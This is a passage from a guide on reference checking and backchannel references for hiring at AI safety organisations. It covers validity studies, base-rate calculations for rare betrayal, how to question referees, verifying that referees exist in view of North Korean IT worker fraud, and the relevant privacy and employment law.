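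Some references predict less than the referee's confidence suggests. Lado cites work by Carroll and Nash from around 1970, which found that supervisors who had spent less than two months with an employee could not predict their later performance. References also failed when the old occupation differed from the new one, and Lado adds that a reference from one country does not predict work in another. These findings are old and a manager shouldn't treat them as laws, but they are relevant because many candidates for AI safety jobs are changing fields, often across borders. A physics professor may praise a student's experiments accurately and still give the manager little evidence of how the student will do in a policy team.

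Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of co-workers' ratings at 0.49, which shows that colleagues as a group know a good deal about how well someone will perform. Employers collect these ratings inside an organisation, for purposes such as promotion, and average them over several people. Colleagues might rate their friends highly, but Schmidt and Hunter report that allowing for friendship did not change how well the ratings predicted performance. Part of the ratings' advantage over references must come from predicting work in the same organisation, which is easier. Another part probably comes from asking many people whom the candidate did not choose.

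How much an extra referee helps depends on how independent the referees' mistakes are. Suppose each referee's rating has a validity of 0.26 and any two referees' ratings correlate at 0.2, an invented figure. Averaging three ratings gives a validity of 0.26 × √(3 ÷ 1.4), or about 0.38. If the ratings correlate at 0.7, because all three referees have heard the same stories, averaging gives only 0.29, and the manager learns little more from three calls than from one. The same reasoning applies to several warnings that come from a single source.

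### Structured reference checks

Employers can ask every referee the same questions about the same kinds of behaviour and have them answer on the same scale. The case for this rests mostly on evidence from interviews, where the revised validity estimates are 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. A manager who asks different people an open-ended question about different candidates, such as "Is there anything we should know?", has no way to compare the answers.

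Structure doesn't guarantee validity, though. The validity of structured interviews varies so much between settings that Sackett and colleagues expect it to fall below 0.18 in about a tenth of them, which is no better than the average unstructured interview. References might vary just as much.

Software companies now sell structured checks in which several referees rate a candidate online. *Web-based Multisource Reference Checking* (Hedricks, Robie and Oswald, 2013) is one of the few studies so far of whether the scores are consistent and whether employers benefit. With so few studies, an employer has better grounds for borrowing the structured method from interviews than for relying on a vendor's validity figure.

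In *Reference Checking*, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advises federal agencies to use references late, when choosing among a handful of finalists. This timing suits a method that is right 58 per cent of the time, because finalists are often so close that nothing else separates them and even a small advantage is useful.

### Why the studies say little about betrayal

Nearly everything above is about job performance, mostly as supervisors judge it. Someone who steals model weights may be an excellent engineer until the theft is discovered, and would count as a success in a validity study. Alfozan's former colleagues at Meta may have been right about his work whether or not the charges against him are true.

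Integrity tests, questionnaires employers use to screen for dishonesty, provide more relevant evidence. Schmidt and Hunter report that these tests predict misbehaviour such as stealing from the employer, fighting and sabotaging equipment. But fights and petty theft are common enough for researchers to count, while passing secrets to a foreign government is too rare.

Suppose that 1 new hire in 200 would seriously betray the employer's trust. This rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Schmidt and Hunter note that validity studies usually had 40 to 70 employees. At that rate, even a study of 70 would have only about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one betrayer. To compare the references of 50 betrayers with everyone else's, researchers would need to record references for 10,000 people before they started work and then follow them for years.

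Even a study of that size would miss cases. It would count people who were never caught betraying their employer as good hires. Candidates rejected because of a bad reference never get the chance to betray the employer or prove the referee wrong. And a company that has quietly caught an insider may prefer not to tell researchers. So a referee's claim to spot untrustworthy people is nearly impossible to test, even for the referee.

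### What a warning means when the problem is rare

Without good studies, a manager can still work out what a reference would be worth at an assumed level of accuracy. Suppose that references raise a flag, meaning some kind of warning sign, on 30 per cent of the candidates who would turn out badly and 5 per cent of those who would be fine. A flag on someone who would have been fine is a false alarm. These rates are invented too, but they are not unfair to references. For a problem that affects 1 candidate in 10, they produce a correlation of about 0.28 between the flag and the outcome, close to what Schmidt and Hunter found for ordinary performance.

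In a hypothetical pool of 20,000 candidates, 1 in 200 would betray the employer's trust. That makes 100 betrayers and 19,900 sound people. References flag 30 of the betrayers and 5 per cent of the sound people, which is 995. About 97 per cent of the 1,025 flagged candidates would therefore have been fine.

A clean reference should change the decision even less. Of the 18,975 candidates without a flag, 70 are still betrayers, so the risk drops only from 0.5 per cent to 0.37 per cent. On these numbers, a manager who feels reassured after two warm phone calls has learned almost nothing about the risk of betrayal.

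The same references are much more informative about more common problems. Suppose 1 candidate in 10 would mistreat colleagues. Among 1,000 candidates, references flag 30 of the 100 who would and 45 of the 900 who would not. A flag then raises the risk from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, while a clean reference lowers it to about 7.6 per cent.

The difference comes entirely from the base rate, how common the problem is among candidates before anyone checks. Whatever the initial odds of a bad outcome, a flag multiplies them by 6 (30 ÷ 5) and a clean reference multiplies them by about 0.74 (70 ÷ 95). If the odds were tiny to begin with, they are still small after a flag.

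| Candidates with the problem | Risk after a flag | Risk after a clean reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.9% | 0.37% |
| 1 in 50 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 40% | 7.6% |
| 1 in 4 | 67% | 20% |

The results also depend on how accurate the references are. The next table keeps the original rates of betrayal (1 in 200) and mistreatment (1 in 10) but varies the shares of bad and good hires that references flag.

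| Bad hires flagged | Good hires flagged | Betrayal: risk after flag / clean | Mistreatment: risk after flag / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 2.9% / 0.37% | 40% / 7.6% |
| 60% | 5% | 5.7% / 0.21% | 57% / 4.5% |
| 30% | 1% | 13% / 0.35% | 77% / 7.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.47% | 18% / 9.5% |

Cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent strengthens a flag as evidence far more than catching twice as many bad hires would. A manager can reduce false alarms by ignoring vague unease and counting only specific things the referee saw. This will probably lose some real warnings too, so the third row is a little optimistic.

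The last row may be the most realistic for betrayal. Since thieves hide what they do from colleagues, references probably flag fewer than 30 per cent of them. References may still flag just as many sound people as before, since colleagues can find someone secretive or odd for many reasons. A flag then raises the estimated risk of betrayal from 0.5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

At the original rates, an employer that checks 20 finalists a year and rejects everyone with a flag would turn away about ten sound people in a decade. The manager would probably believe that hiring them would have been a mistake. Over the same decade, the employer would have roughly a one-in-four chance of stopping at least one betrayer.

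### When a missed bad hire costs far more than a wrong rejection

A security-minded manager may reply that a 3 per cent chance of losing the model weights is intolerable, even if the candidate is probably innocent. The manager can be right, because hiring the wrong person could do far more harm than rejecting an innocent one.

Suppose rejecting a sound candidate does 1 unit of harm and hiring a bad one does C units. If p is the chance that the candidate is bad, hiring does p × C units of harm on average and rejecting does 1 − p. Rejecting does less harm on average when C is greater than (1 − p) ÷ p. The original rates give the following thresholds.

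| Problem | Reject a flagged candidate if C is above | Reject even a clean candidate if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal, 1 in 200 | 33 | 270 |
| Mistreatment, 1 in 10 | 1.5 | 12 |

The reference changes the decision only when C lies between a row's two numbers. If a betrayal would be 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the manager should hire the flagged candidate anyway. If it would be 100 times as bad, the manager should reject the flagged candidate and hire the clean one. At 1,000 times, the manager should hire neither, and no amount of ordinary praise would change that.

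Most jobs at small AI safety organisations probably belong at the low end of the top row, since a leaked draft or an indiscreet remark is harmful but survivable. A flag about betrayal should rarely decide these cases, especially a vague one like "something felt off". But a believable report of mistreatment, such as bullying, deserves serious attention, because few managers would say that hiring a bully is less than one and a half times as bad as losing a good candidate.

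The calculation assumes that a wrong rejection leaves the post empty. Often a runner-up is nearly as good, so the employer loses very little by rejecting the flagged candidate. C then rises, and it becomes rational for the employer to act on weak warnings. The loss falls on the rejected candidate, and the employer's calculation leaves it out. If every employer in the field reasons this way, none has an incentive to check whether a warning is false. An employer that counts the candidate's loss as well as its own will require stronger evidence before acting on a warning.

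Looking into a flag often takes little effort compared with the harm from either mistake. Suppose the manager finds another source who has the same error rates and knows the candidate independently. If that source also raises a flag, the risk of betrayal rises from 2.9 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the risk of mistreatment from 40 per cent to 80. If the new source gives a good report, the risks fall to about 2.2 and 33 per cent, so a good report does not cancel a warning about mistreatment. In these calculations a clean reference is always weak evidence, because most bad hires have one.

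For the most dangerous access, reducing C makes more sense than refining p further, because the employer can control what a new engineer can open but cannot make references much better at finding the one person in 200. If a betrayal would do 300 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, even a candidate with clean references is too risky at the original rates. If staged access cuts the possible harm by nine-tenths, C falls to 30 and even the flagged candidate is just worth hiring, provided the delay and supervision are not too burdensome.

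## Choosing, contacting and questioning referees

A manager can get better references than average, mostly by finding out before the call who could have seen the relevant conduct and telling the candidate what will happen. The order matters because once a manager has messaged an old friend about a candidate, it is too late to ask whether the candidate minds.

### Telling the candidate first

Before anyone outside the hiring team hears the candidate's name, the manager should explain when the checks will happen, whom the team would like to speak to and what it will ask. For a post with access to partners' unpublished results, the message might read:

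> If we get close to an offer, we'd like to talk to someone who managed you, someone who handled confidential work alongside you, and someone junior to you. We'll ask how you dealt with private information, mistakes and pressure, and what you were like to work with. We may know other people you've worked with, and we'll check with you before contacting them. Is there anyone you'd rather we didn't contact? We won't approach your current employer unless you say we can.

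This may also make candidates more frank. The hiring manual *Who*, which Hutchinson recommends, suggests telling candidates that the team will speak to their boss after the interview, because people describe their record more accurately when they expect someone to check it.

A candidate who asks the team not to contact someone often has an ordinary reason. The person may be their current boss, or someone they once made a complaint about. The manager can ask for the reason, and then for somebody else who saw the same work. One exclusion shouldn't count against a candidate. If a candidate excludes everybody from a four-year job, the manager needs to find out why, and should start by asking the candidate.

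### Asking people the candidate did not name

Hutchinson's case for informal references depends on the manager knowing the referee, so it applies equally when the manager calls a mutual acquaintance with the candidate's consent. Secrecy only prevents the candidate from coaching the referee or objecting to the call.

The commenter on Hutchinson's post who now turns down most requests for informal references usually asks the hiring manager whether they can get the candidate's consent. One reason is that when someone leaves a job on bad terms, the former employer may have signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise them. A referee bound by one has to decline and can't explain why, so the manager will probably guess that the candidate did something terrible.

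The commenter's other reasons concern trust. Many informal reference calls would make the candidate uncomfortable if they knew about them. Hiring managers have even asked the commenter about people the commenter was managing at the time. Often those people had already mentioned that they were looking for work, but for anyone who hadn't, the call would have revealed their job search to their boss.

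Kaplan-Moss has the same worry in *Yes, You Should Check References*, a guide for people who hire software engineers, and so limits who can serve as a backchannel referee. The referee must know the candidate well enough to be accurate, and the manager must know the referee well enough to trust them not to use the news against the candidate. Few candidates share such an acquaintance with the manager. Kaplan-Moss thinks it unfair to reject anyone for lacking one, because an employer that insisted on one would hire only from its own circle.

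A hiring team can contact unlisted referees without doing so in secret. Osman, in *Soliciting Back-Channel References*, suggests telling candidates that the team may contact other people it knows, and asking whether there is anyone they would not want to learn of the application. The manager can also name the referee, but Osman points out that the referee may not want the candidate to know they talked. The manager can instead ask about a place and a period, such as "people from your second year at the lab", without naming anyone.

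The main objection to giving notice, and a fair one, is that a dishonest candidate will warn their friends. US clearance investigators accept the same risk, even though they protect much more dangerous secrets. Applicants sign releases, and *Investigations & Clearance Process*, a public page from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that investigates them, lists friends, co-workers, landlords, family and neighbours as people investigators may contact. Investigators still talk to people the applicant did not choose, but the applicant knows in advance that they will.

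### Early or late

In *How to Check References*, Kaplan-Moss argues for waiting to call referees. The calls take time and seldom separate one good candidate from another. Each call also carries some risk that the candidate's employer will learn of the job search, and it is unfair to expose people to that risk unless the team is fairly sure it wants them. Kaplan-Moss therefore asks for references in the same message as a tentative offer, then makes the calls while the two sides discuss pay. A candidate should not resign from their current job until the team confirms that the checks are finished.

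OPM advises using references to choose among a few finalists, which puts the checks slightly earlier. The difference matters less than it seems because both approaches check references after the work test, when the team has its own evidence to weigh against a lukewarm report.

An early backchannel reference tends to select for people who cause little friction. The manager knows almost nothing else about the candidate yet, so a remark like "can be a bit difficult" may end the application before anyone has seen their work. This may exclude someone who repeatedly told a director that a safety evaluation was inadequate. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

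Kaplan-Moss uses backchannels early, but only as a light screen through a trusted mutual contact. Strong enthusiasm may move a candidate to the front of the interview queue, a report that someone is terrible to work with leads to closer questioning in the interviews, and anything in between counts for little. This is much better than rejecting people on a rumour, but it still favours candidates with well-placed acquaintances, because only they can jump the queue. A warning can also bias the interviews, since an interviewer who expects arrogance will probably see it. To reduce that bias, the person who hears the warning could turn it into a question for every candidate without telling the interviewers whom it concerned.

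For most posts, reference calls belong at the end of the hiring process, unless a work trial involves sensitive material. If a candidate will spend two days with unreleased evaluation results, the team should ask referees about the candidate's discretion before the trial starts. The team could also avoid the problem by giving the candidate harmless material.

### Finding people who saw the relevant conduct

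Kaplan-Moss asks for two or three referees, ideally including a manager, and does not expect any from the candidate's current employer. For a sensitive role, it helps to ask for someone who shared confidential work with the candidate and someone junior to them. Asking for "someone who reported to you, or an intern you supervised" produces names that a candidate would not have offered unprompted and makes the list harder to fill with friends.

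Clearance investigators find references beyond those the applicant lists, and call them "developed" references. eCFR's *Attachment B to Subpart B of Part 147*, a rule still in the US federal code in July 2026, requires four references for a Top Secret investigation, at least two of them developed. All four should know the applicant socially if possible, and together they should cover at least the last seven years. Investigators must also interview supervisors or co-workers from each job that lasted six months or more, neighbours from the last three years, and any spouse the applicant divorced in the last ten years.

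To find these people, investigators working under *DCID 6/4 Annex B*, an older directive for the US intelligence agencies, end each interview with a reference by asking for more names. If the person reports something bad, the investigator asks who else could confirm it. DCSA also describes investigators canvassing neighbourhoods. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Sources Your Key to a Speedy Background Investigation* (2019), an investigator can line up additional people more easily when the listed references cooperate.

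An AI safety employer can borrow the closing question, "Who else worked closely with them on that?", without contacting the candidate's neighbours. The question can lead to people the candidate didn't pick, even when the manager knows nobody in the candidate's past. The manager checks each new name with the candidate before making contact. The new person may have heard the same office stories as the one who suggested them, so it's worth asking how they know what they know.

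### Which sources turn up problems

*SSBI Source Yield* (Carney, 1996), a study from the US Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), examined which sources produce adverse information in clearance investigations. Experienced security officials read the files of 1,028 first-time investigations from four agencies and recorded who had supplied each piece of adverse information. The study included only cases with some problem in the person's background, so the results don't show how common problems are or how often a source raised a false alarm.

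The most productive source was the person under investigation, who disclosed the problem in 81 per cent of cases. They did so on the questionnaire in 60 per cent of cases and in an interview in another 21 per cent.

| Source | Cases in which investigators used it | Gave information about a problem | Gave information the person had not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former spouse | 163 | 62% | 12.3% |
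| Financial records | 987 | 29% | 7.2% |
| Supervisors and co-workers | 1,005 | 24% | 5.6% |
| **Developed references** | **963** | **18%** | **4.2%** |
| Relatives | 204 | 53% | 3.9% |
| Local police records | 1,001 | 30% | 3.3% |
| **Listed references** | **928** | **15%** | **3.2%** |
| Neighbours | 983 | 10% | 2.3% |

Developed references revealed undisclosed problems in 40 cases and listed references in 30, a difference that could easily be chance and is smaller than people who favour backchannels might expect. Interviews with people from the workplace revealed such problems in 56 cases. At least in these investigations, whether a referee had worked with the person seems to have mattered more than whether the person had supplied the referee's name.

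This counts against the idea that referees reveal much more just because the candidate didn't choose them. It doesn't directly test Hutchinson's argument, because a government investigator is a stranger to the people they interview, and someone might tell a friend what they would never tell an official.

Carney also found that people played down their problems. The person's account matched other sources on how serious the problem was in only three of the 45 cases that ended in denial or resignation. In the rest, the person made it sound milder. But these cases came from a group that Carney selected because the person had not provided solid information about the main problem, so little candour was to be expected.

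In later PERSEREC research, *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS* (Kramer, Crawford and Richmond, 2005) evaluated a system for reinvestigating people who already had clearances. Investigators skipped interviews with references and neighbours unless another source had raised a concern. For the study, investigators reopened a random sample of 391 cases where nothing had come up and did the skipped interviews. These produced relevant information in four cases, all of it fairly minor. Skipping them had saved about 22 per cent of the resources.

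Kramer and colleagues also summarise a 2001 study of 4,721 such reinvestigations. Depending on the agency, the questionnaire, the interview with the person and a credit report together identified 87 to 95 per cent of the cases with any relevant information, and at least 92 per cent of the cases in which an agency later took action.

These findings suggest that an employer should question the candidate before anyone else. Asking "Have you ever shared something you shouldn't have? What happened next?" takes two minutes, and the answer gives the referees something to confirm or contradict. A private employer should expect less candour than an investigator gets, because lying on its application form won't normally lead to prosecution. The mix of problems in Carney's sample also differed from the problems that worry most AI safety employers. Money was the most common, at 28 per cent, and only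 20 of the 1,028 cases had a security violation as the first problem on file. The figures are therefore weak evidence about who notices that a colleague can't keep a secret.

### Checking that the referee exists

Some candidates invent their referees. The best-documented cases involve North Korea, which places thousands of IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the state. The FBI's October announcement *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that these workers almost always take data out of the company, since most of them have to record their screens for their superiors.

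According to the *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), issued by the U.S. Department of State, Department of the Treasury and FBI, these workers often give false contact details for previous employers in their application documents. Their online profiles may use the names of a Western company's real employees, with email addresses that closely resemble the company's. Once hired, some have recommended other North Korean workers to the same employer.

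One person can also pose as both the candidate and the referee. *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes a worker who ran at least 12 identities in Europe and the United States in late 2024. The worker supplied fabricated references and used some of the identities to vouch for others. Workers who lost their jobs have also tried to provide references for their other identities so that the same company would rehire them.

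The 2022 guidance recommends finding a past employer's contact details through a search engine or business database, and ignoring those the applicant gives. For a reference call, this means looking up the organisation's website, phoning the main number or writing to an address listed there, and asking for the referee. This needs some care if the candidate still works there. The first message can ask whether the person is willing to give a reference for a former colleague, without naming the candidate until the call.

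Kaplan-Moss prefers to reach referees at personal email addresses, which keeps the conversation out of their employers' records. But anyone can open a personal account in a referee's name, so the manager can first confirm the personal address through a work channel and then use only that address.

North Korean workers often use stolen identities, so a genuine former supervisor may give a warm, honest account of the person whose name the applicant has taken. The manager should ask the referee for details, such as which project the two worked on and who else was involved, and compare them with what the applicant said. If the candidate agrees, showing the referee a photograph or holding a short three-way video call would settle most remaining doubts.

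An advantage of backchannel references is that an acquaintance the manager has known for years is hard to fake. A well-established professional profile is weaker proof than it looks because, according to the October announcement, workers pay Americans for access to accounts with years of real activity. They also pay people to sit interviews, appear on camera and verify false identities. The FBI (2025) has advised companies to verify employment and education directly with the institutions, meet in person where possible and give no access to systems until the background check is complete.

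The October announcement also warns companies that aggressive measures are unusually likely to raise false alarms. No single sign identifies these workers reliably, and blocking applicants by name shuts out qualified people and victims of identity theft. A referee who is hard to reach usually has an innocent reason, such as being on holiday.

### The conversation

Osman suggests that the team member who knows the referee best should write to the referee, and offers a sample email. It names the candidate and the job, mentions a possible offer and asks whether the referee can share anything about the candidate's suitability. The message is friendly but has two weaknesses. The referee learns of the application before agreeing to keep it quiet, and because the question is open, the manager may get an answer that can't be compared with anyone else's.

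Kaplan-Moss recommends a phone or video call of 15 to 20 minutes at a time the referee chooses, since people say more aloud than in writing and the manager can follow up. For referees who insist on email, five to seven short questions is about the limit. Under DCID 6/4 Annex B, investigators interview people in person and in private, and must explain in their report any interview done by telephone. Few small employers could justify interviewing in person, but the privacy is worth copying, because a referee is unlikely to describe a colleague's problems where coworkers can overhear.

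For a job with access to secrets, the manager might begin like this:

> Thanks for making the time. The candidate has agreed that we can talk to former colleagues. The job involves other organisations' unpublished work, so I'll ask mostly about things you saw yourself. "I don't know" is a fine answer. If there's something you aren't free to discuss, say so, and I won't guess at the reason. Please don't tell me anything confidential to make a point. I'm taking notes, and I can't promise that the candidate will never see them.

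That last sentence may make the conversation with the manager less candid. A promise of absolute secrecy would probably make it more candid, but data protection law or a lawsuit could force the employer to break that promise.

The interviewer next asks how the referee knows the candidate, including how long and how recently they worked together and how often the referee saw the candidate's work. DCID 6/4 Annex B has investigators ask every source about the length and nature of the association, because everything else the source says depends on it. The interviewer then asks every referee the core questions in the same words.

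| Question | A useful answer | A useless answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidences:** "What private material did they handle, and what were the rules? Can you remember a time when it would have been easy to share it?" | "A partner sent us results for an unreleased model. At dinner a friend asked how it had done, and they said they couldn't discuss it. The next week they noticed that the whole company could open the folder, and got it locked." | "Completely trustworthy. I'd trust them with my life." |
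| **Mistakes:** "Tell me about a mistake of theirs that mattered. How did you find out about it?" | "They sent a draft report to the wrong mailing list. They told me within ten minutes and had already started writing to the people on it." | "They hold themselves to very high standards." |
| **Pressure:** "What was the most stressful stretch you saw them go through? Did they cut any corners?" | "Two days before a deadline they still didn't have access to the data. I offered them my password. They said no, and told the client we'd be late." | "Great in a crisis." |

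A useful answer describes an event that the manager could ask another person about. It needn't be flattering. One of the most useful things a referee could say is, "They twice pasted a partner's draft into a public chatbot, our manager explained the rule, and I didn't see it happen again over the next year." This shows a weakness and how the candidate responded to correction. It also shows that nobody had explained the rule beforehand.

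Bad questions cause most useless answers. If a referee replies "completely trustworthy", the manager should ask what they saw that makes them think so, and give them time to answer. Some referees will have nothing to add because they never saw the candidate handle anything private, so their answer provides no information on that point, however warm it sounded.

Three further questions are worth asking. "When they disagreed with a decision about safety or security, what did they do?" helps to distinguish a person who raised an alarm from one who leaked. "How did they treat people with less power than them?" is about a more common problem than betrayal, so the answer should influence the manager more. Kaplan-Moss considers "Would you work with them again?" the best question, and a stronger test than asking whether the manager should hire them. For a sensitive post, the manager can also ask,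 "Would you be comfortable if they had access to your own team's confidential files?"

Kaplan-Moss also asks what the candidate needed to improve and whether they did. Referees who won't name a weakness will often describe one in the past tense. Kaplan-Moss ends by asking if there is anything else the manager should know, then stays silent long enough for a hesitant referee to decide whether to say more.

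Kaplan-Moss treats a long pause before an answer as a likely sign of trouble. It may be, but people also pause because they are speaking a second language or trying to be exact. The fair response is to ask, "You hesitated there. Is there something specific?" If nothing specific follows, the pause shouldn't go into the assessment.

When a referee reports something bad, DCID 6/4 Annex B has a good list of follow-up questions. Investigators ask how serious the conduct was, how often it happened and how recently, what led to it, whether anyone was pressuring the person, and whether the person has changed since. They also try to find out whether the source has a grudge. Then they ask the subject for their own version. A manager should also do this before relying on the report.

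Other parts of the same directive are a poor model for a private employer. Investigators ask references about the subject's family, finances, drinking, mental health and loyalty to the United States. An American employer that asked a referee about a candidate's health before making an offer would probably break the Americans with Disabilities Act, because it may not ask a third party what it couldn't ask the candidate. The same generally applies to any other question that would be improper in an interview.

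### Notes and comparison

The manager should write up each call the same day and record what the referee saw separately from what anyone concluded. A filled-in note could look like this.

| Heading | Note |
|---|---|
| **Saw** | Left a partner's draft on the office printer twice in spring 2025. Fetched it both times when the referee mentioned it. |
| **Heard from others** | Was rude to an outside auditor, according to the office manager. |
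| **Referee's judgement** | "A bit careless but very honest. I'd work with them again." |
| **Manager's thoughts** | The printer was in a locked office, so this may be minor. Ask the candidate about the auditor. |

Without the divisions, the manager might within a week reduce all of this to "careless, difficult with auditors" and repeat that to colleagues as if the referee had said it. Reading the "saw" line back to the referee at the end of the call takes a few seconds and catches misunderstandings.

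If two people join the call, each should rate the answers before they discuss them. The manager should also rate each referee's answers before phoning the next, so that a very positive first account doesn't affect how they judge the second. Osman passes on a suggestion to discount praise by 30 per cent and amplify criticism by the same amount, but admits that the number is arbitrary. Discounting praise makes sense, but amplifying criticism would produce more false alarms, which are already the main weakness of warnings about rare problems.

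The team can compare finalists fairly only if it makes a similar effort to check each one. Suppose each referee has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a sound candidate, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 per cent with two referees and about 26 per cent with six. If half the team knows someone to ask about a well-connected candidate, that candidate therefore runs a greater risk of a false alarm than a newcomer with two referees, even if both are equally trustworthy. Before it starts calling referees, the team should decide how many calls to make for each finalist, and it should make more only to resolve a specific doubt.

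When accounts conflict, it helps to look first at what each referee was in a position to see.

### The law on asking

In the United States, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that an employer gets from a consumer reporting agency, which includes most background-check companies. It generally does not cover a manager who personally phones a candidate's former colleagues. If the employer hires a company to do the checking, it must first tell the candidate in a separate written document and get their written permission. Before the employer rejects anyone because of the report, it must give them a copy of it and a summary of their rights.

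The act has additional rules for reports based on an agency's interviews about someone's character or reputation. The employer must tell the candidate that it has asked for such a report, and that they can request details of its nature and scope. The agency may include adverse information from an acquaintance only if it has tried to confirm the information with someone who has independent, direct knowledge, or if the acquaintance is the best possible source. Managers who make their own calls don't have to confirm adverse information this way, but it would be a good rule for them to adopt. Outside recruiters can be exempt from the act if, among other conditions, the candidate consents before the recruiter starts collecting information.

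California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, goes further. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside agency for information about a person's character, reputation or way of life, whether or not the agency interviewed anyone. The employer must identify the agency, explain the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the candidate a copy of the report. A candidate can sue for actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater. This makes it hard for a lab to have a security firm investigate a finalist secretly.

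The Californian act also covers some checks that employers do themselves. An employer that looks up public records on a candidate, such as convictions or lawsuits, must normally give the candidate what it found within seven days. An ordinary reference call doesn't trigger this duty, because a former colleague's opinion isn't a public record. Larger companies have separate obligations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, including telling applicants what categories of personal information they collect.

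European law focuses more on the information than on who gathered it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer that gets personal data about a candidate from someone else must tell the candidate where the data came from and what it is being used for, within a month at the latest. Some exceptions apply, such as when telling the candidate would seriously damage the purpose of the processing, but a general preference for discretion is unlikely to qualify. The rules apply once the manager puts the conversation in an email or a candidate's file. A privacy notice that mentions "trusted informal advisors", like the one 80,000 Hours uses, tells candidates that such inquiries happen but doesn't identify the specific inquiries made about them.

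European regulators doubt that job applicants can freely refuse a prospective employer, so employers usually rely on a legal basis other than consent, such as their legitimate interest in checking a hire. Asking the candidate is still considerate, but it doesn't replace the notice.

The United Kingdom has kept most of the GDPR, but its Data Protection Act 2018 exempts references given in confidence for employment purposes from the duties to notify people and to give them access to their data. The exemption covers both the employer that gives the reference and the one that receives it. It is less clear whether a two-line reply on a messaging app qualifies.

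France has one of the strictest rules. Its labour code forbids employers to collect personal information about a job candidate by any method they haven't disclosed to the candidate beforehand. Their questions must also have a direct and necessary connection with the job. A manager in Paris who quietly messages a mutual friend about a finalist would find it hard to comply, even if the question were harmless.

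## Vouching for someone: what to say and what is at stake

A referee who vouches for a candidate tells the employer "you can trust this person", often without giving the evidence. The employer may still have good reason to listen if the referee has seen things that no CV or work test would show, and if the referee would lose standing by being wrong.

Employers often can't tell from the words whether a referee is in that position. "I'd trust them completely" sounds the same from someone who shared confidential work with the candidate for two years and from someone who met them at three conferences.

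### When people recommend the right person

*Who Gets the Job Referral?* (Beaman and Magruder, 2012) uses a simple model of when an employee will recommend the better of two friends. One friend seems good at the job, while the other seems less good but would be more grateful, or is family. The employee judges a friend's ability correctly with probability β, which is 0.5 for a pure guess and 1 for certain knowledge. The employer pays a bonus P if the recommended friend turns out to be good. The employee gets s in extra favours or affection for recommending the less able friend.

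If the employee picks the friend who seems good, the chance of earning the bonus is β. If they pick the other, it is 1 − β, but they also gain s. They therefore do better by recommending the friend who seems good when

P > s ÷ (2β − 1)

For most referees, P is the standing they would lose by being wrong. If a referee judges people correctly 90 per cent of the time, P must be more than 1.25 times s. At 60 per cent it must be more than five times s, and at 50 per cent no value of P is big enough, because the referee is guessing. A flat finder's fee cancels out of the comparison, because the employee gets it however well the friend does. It may bring an employer more names, but under this model there is no reason to expect better ones.

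Vouches go wrong when s is large, and it often is. The candidate may be the referee's friend, partner or former student. The referee may want an ally inside the organisation, or want to move a difficult colleague out of their team.

They also go wrong when β is close to a half because the referee never saw the relevant conduct. Someone who has written five public papers with a candidate may be able to judge the candidate's research well but not know whether the candidate can keep a secret.

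Referees who pass on another person's trust have a similar problem. Suppose a colleague judges candidates correctly 80 per cent of the time, and each person who repeats a judgement conveys it correctly at the same rate. A manager then gets the right answer 68 per cent of the time second-hand and 61 per cent third-hand. These rates are invented, but accuracy does decline with each retelling, and a manager can easily miss this when they respect the last person in the chain.

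Finally, the referee may face no consequences for being wrong, especially about trustworthiness. At the invented rate of 1 betrayal in 200 hires, a referee who vouched for ten people chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of being right about all ten and looking like an excellent judge of character. Bad engineering comes to light much more often, so a referee risks more by overpraising someone's code than by overpraising their integrity.

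### Experiments on recommenders

To test the model, Beaman and Magruder recruited men door to door in a residential area of Kolkata in 2009 for a short job. The 561 men in the main part of the study arranged coloured swatches according to logical rules. They earned 135 rupees (about $3), more than the median daily income there. The researchers then offered to pay each man for bringing back a male friend or relative who would be good at the same puzzles. They randomly offered each man either a flat fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, or 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees that depended on how well the friend or relative did.

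About 72 per cent of the men brought someone. Before the friends started, the researchers announced that every man offered a bonus would get the full amount regardless of his friend's score. This removed any reason for a man to pay his friend to try harder, so differences in the friends' scores should reflect whom the men had chosen.

With the larger bonus on offer, the men were about 8 percentage points more likely to bring a coworker and 7 points less likely to bring a relative. Those are big shifts from the flat-fee rates of about 13 and 15 per cent. But the friends did no better on average. Only men who had done well at the puzzles brought friends who scored higher, and only when the larger bonus depended on the friend's score. The larger bonus raised the friend's score by 0.37 standard deviations more for a man who had scored one standard deviation above the mean than for an average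 scorer.

The good scorers could also partly predict how many puzzles their friends would solve, while the researchers found no sign that the poor scorers could. This advantage hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the friends' age, education, occupation, income and scores on two standard reasoning tests. These men apparently knew something about their friends that an employer could not easily have learned from a CV.

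In *Why the Referential Treatment*, Pallais and Sands (2016) studied whether recommended people do better than others, using oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers now called Upwork. *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes three experiments involving 1,266 workers. The researchers hired freelancers, invited them to recommend others, and hired both the people they recommended and applicants nobody had recommended.

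Recommended workers were about 11 percentage points more likely to submit their work and do so on time than unrecommended workers with similar CVs. They were also 20 points more likely to carry on with the job. To check that they weren't just doing well for a friend's employer, the researchers offered both groups a different job under another firm's name, without contacting the people who had made the recommendations. The 173 recommended workers who accepted still did better than the 92 unrecommended ones.

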